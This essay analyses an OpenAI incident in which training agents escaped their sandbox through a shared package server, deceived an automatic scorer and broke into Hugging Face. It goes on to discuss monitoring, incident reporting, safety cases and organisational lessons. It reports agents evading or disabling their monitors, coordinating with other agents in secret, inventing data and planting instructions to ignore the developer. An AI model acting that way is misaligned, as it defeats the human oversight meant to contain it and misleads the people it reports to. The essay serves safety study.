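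METR had wanted a fuller inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises its proposal, which included tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months. The August investigation covered neither subject, so the only evidence about training comes from OpenAI. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, by law if necessary.

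### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published a four-part plan covering security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The table groups the plan's main measures, along with two immediate ones, by the labels used for earlier cases.

| Change | Kind |
|---|---|
| Remove the package server from the test environment and block ExploitGym | Patch |
| Train models against the kinds of misbehaviour seen in the incident | Patch |
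| Run risky code in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network control | Practice |
| Use OpenAI's own models to attack its research systems regularly | Practice |
| Monitor the reasoning and actions of all models connected to tools | Practice |
| Pause the work after a very serious alert unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is false | Practice |
| Set levels of misbehaviour at which staff must intervene in training | Practice |
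| Settle in advance who can stop work, isolate systems and approve a restart | Practice |

The pause rule most directly addresses what went wrong before the break-in. On 27 June, staff found that an alert was real and let the test continue. Under the new rule, if the monitoring system rated the alert as serious enough, they would have to stop the test unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

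The network controls may also prevent failures that nobody has foreseen. In July, isolation depended heavily on one server. OpenAI now wants several independent barriers, so that agents would have to get past all of them. As with other combined safeguards, the benefit depends on how independent the barriers are.

Monitoring relies on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The July agents wrote very openly about their cheating in their chain of thought, even while they tried to deceive the scorer. Monitoring would be much less useful if a later model stopped writing this down. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

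OpenAI found that agents joined the message board more often when their tasks were harder and they could reason for longer. This finding is closer to a theory than any of the changes are. The company would have the beginnings of a theory if it measured this relationship for one model and correctly forecast the rate for the next, but it has not published such a forecast. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains more broadly that companies respond to AI's problems after they occur instead of planning for them.

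In October, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour, and said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI already required an automatic reviewer for all such work and had expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. The same kind of reviewer had flagged most of the dangerous actions in preliminary experiments on the July records, but that success did not carry over to the new failure.

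OpenAI is considering two explanations. The models may not understand why monitoring matters, or they may tend to evade it. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem, but the second would probably require changes to training. The company plans to test pairs of similar situations, rerun the agents from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine activity inside the models.

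Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that both incidents happened during internal work and harmed no outside party. The models involved were already publicly available. In September OpenAI had cancelled the launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than its predecessors in internal tests.

### Reporting a failure before explaining it

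For several weeks after the break-in, other companies could learn little from it. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes the pressure on OpenAI in late July, when its president avoided journalists' questions and the company promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, 36 days after first disclosing the incident.

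Anthropic's Claude models had also broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed several cases of misalignment. This makes it less likely that one badly protected server was the whole explanation, and each company could use the other's reports.

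In early September OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published a framework for sharing them, along with six reports. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes the company's admission that earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI now intends to publish soon after it observes a problem, even if it hasn't yet explained or fixed it. One reason, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, is that other developers may meet the same problem when their systems reach similar abilities.

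Publishing small incidents early can reveal patterns across them, as pilots' confidential reports do. In one of the six reports, agents in training used the package server to communicate. In another, agents that could not open each other's files shared a spreadsheet through a public website. OpenAI blamed a badly configured file system for the second case, fixed it, and later turned off live internet access during training.

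The reports also show how long a failure can go unnoticed. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian account, gives the dates for two of them. In one case, a model failed to find some revenue figures, invented them and claimed that they came from the requested website. OpenAI discovered this after ten days. In the other, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into its summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. That took 22 days to discover. (Models write summaries during long tasks so that they can continue from them.)

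According to a third report, OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the later GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 0.27 per cent, about an eighth as high. Training may have reduced the behaviour, or the newer model may have done it in ways the monitor missed. OpenAI warns that the six cases are individual examples and do not measure how common such behaviour is.

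The company still decides which incidents to publish. Governments have begun to require developers to report incidents, but only the most serious ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the act lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and the agents were mainly trying to deceive an automatic scorer, so it is unclear whether the act would apply.

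The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets such legal duties. Some of these duties apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, a threshold that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework does not use. These reporting rules would not have helped much between May and July, because a developer cannot report an incident whose importance it has not recognised.

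### Safety cases that begin before release

A safety case could force developers to look for such problems earlier. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and railways, aircraft makers and others have used it since. OpenAI plans to require a safety case about monitoring for every category of work its agents launch, and to stop any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

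To see what a safety case might have added on 7 July, suppose OpenAI had written down four claims before restarting its tests:

- The agents can reach nothing outside their sandboxes except the package server.
- The server will not pass their requests to the internet.
- If agents do get out, a monitor will raise an alert.
- Staff will then stop the test in time.

If each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true and the claims are independent, containment and the response each have about a 90 per cent chance of holding, and the chance that both fail is only about 1 per cent. But OpenAI already had evidence against two of the claims. Agents had used the server to reach the internet in May, and staff had let a test continue after an alert in June. Anyone who wrote the argument out honestly would have had to explain why those events would not happen again.

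More testing would not easily have ruled out escapes. If 1,000 agents had tried to get out and failed, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on each agent's chance of escape at 0.3 per cent. According to Wijk and colleagues, the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. At that limit, about 60 of every 20,000 agents would escape. The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, so it does not hold for agents that share their discoveries.

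*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the way AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from other industries, where the University of York, the writers' institution, has long experience of them. Its main objection is that most AI safety cases are arguments for releasing a finished model, which developers test and call safe because they found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker also tests its planes, but its argument rests mainly on engineering decisions made throughout the design. An AI safety case should likewise cover a system's whole life, from the first plans to its withdrawal from use.

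The Hugging Face incident supports this objection. The main model was never meant for release, so a safety case about release would not have covered it. The harmful behavior also developed during training.

The criticism is less fair to some earlier work. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wanted developers to explain why a system was safe enough to develop, which included training it, as well as to release. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that this paper discusses the whole life of a system, but only briefly.

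They also object to proposals for a separate safety case for pre-training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a model trained to work with other agents may behave differently in a test where it can reach them. But developers need some safety argument before training starts, while they can still decide not to train the model. They could meet both needs with a single safety case, begun before training and revised at each stage. OpenAI moved in this direction in August, when it said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

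A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made. On 7 July a hurried author could have cited the rebuilt server as proof that the problem was over. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks as the work goes on. Whether it works that way in an AI company probably depends on whether someone without a stake in the schedule can reject it.

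### Old lessons about organisations

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have overlooked much of what investigators learned from earlier disasters. The title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of a classifier's performance. The paper argues that no such score can establish safety, because safety depends on how models, other software, people and incentives work together, and an accident can happen even if every part does what its designers specified.

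The server that OpenAI's agents shared had real faults, but several other decisions that contributed to the incident were reasonable on their own. OpenAI trained the models to persist because difficult work requires it, trained them to cooperate because that makes them faster, and switched off safeguards to find out what the models could do. The danger came from combining these decisions with impossible tasks and the shared server.

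One neglected lesson is that an organisation may fail to act on what some of its members know. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail in the cold, but the launch went ahead. Similarly, OpenAI's leaders did not learn in time what its staff knew about the message board.

Under commercial pressure, Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it judged a research model safe because a public chatbot had a good record, even though the research model runs without the chatbot's safeguards.

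Kroll and colleagues also claim that people usually knew about the hazards before a disaster and failed to act. Downer's reply to Turner, that warnings are much easier to recognise afterwards, applies here too. They are sceptical of attempts to make AI safe by improving the model, including alignment training, which they class with other improvements to single components. The July incident only partly supports their view. OpenAI missed warnings, but the agents found a new way out partly because of what the model had learned, which better management would not have changed.

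They recommend that companies give safety staff senior positions, reward habitual critics, keep track of who is responsible for each requirement, and examine their own conduct after near misses as well as accidents. The alert of 27 June was a near miss, and OpenAI had two weeks to examine it before its agents broke into Hugging Face.
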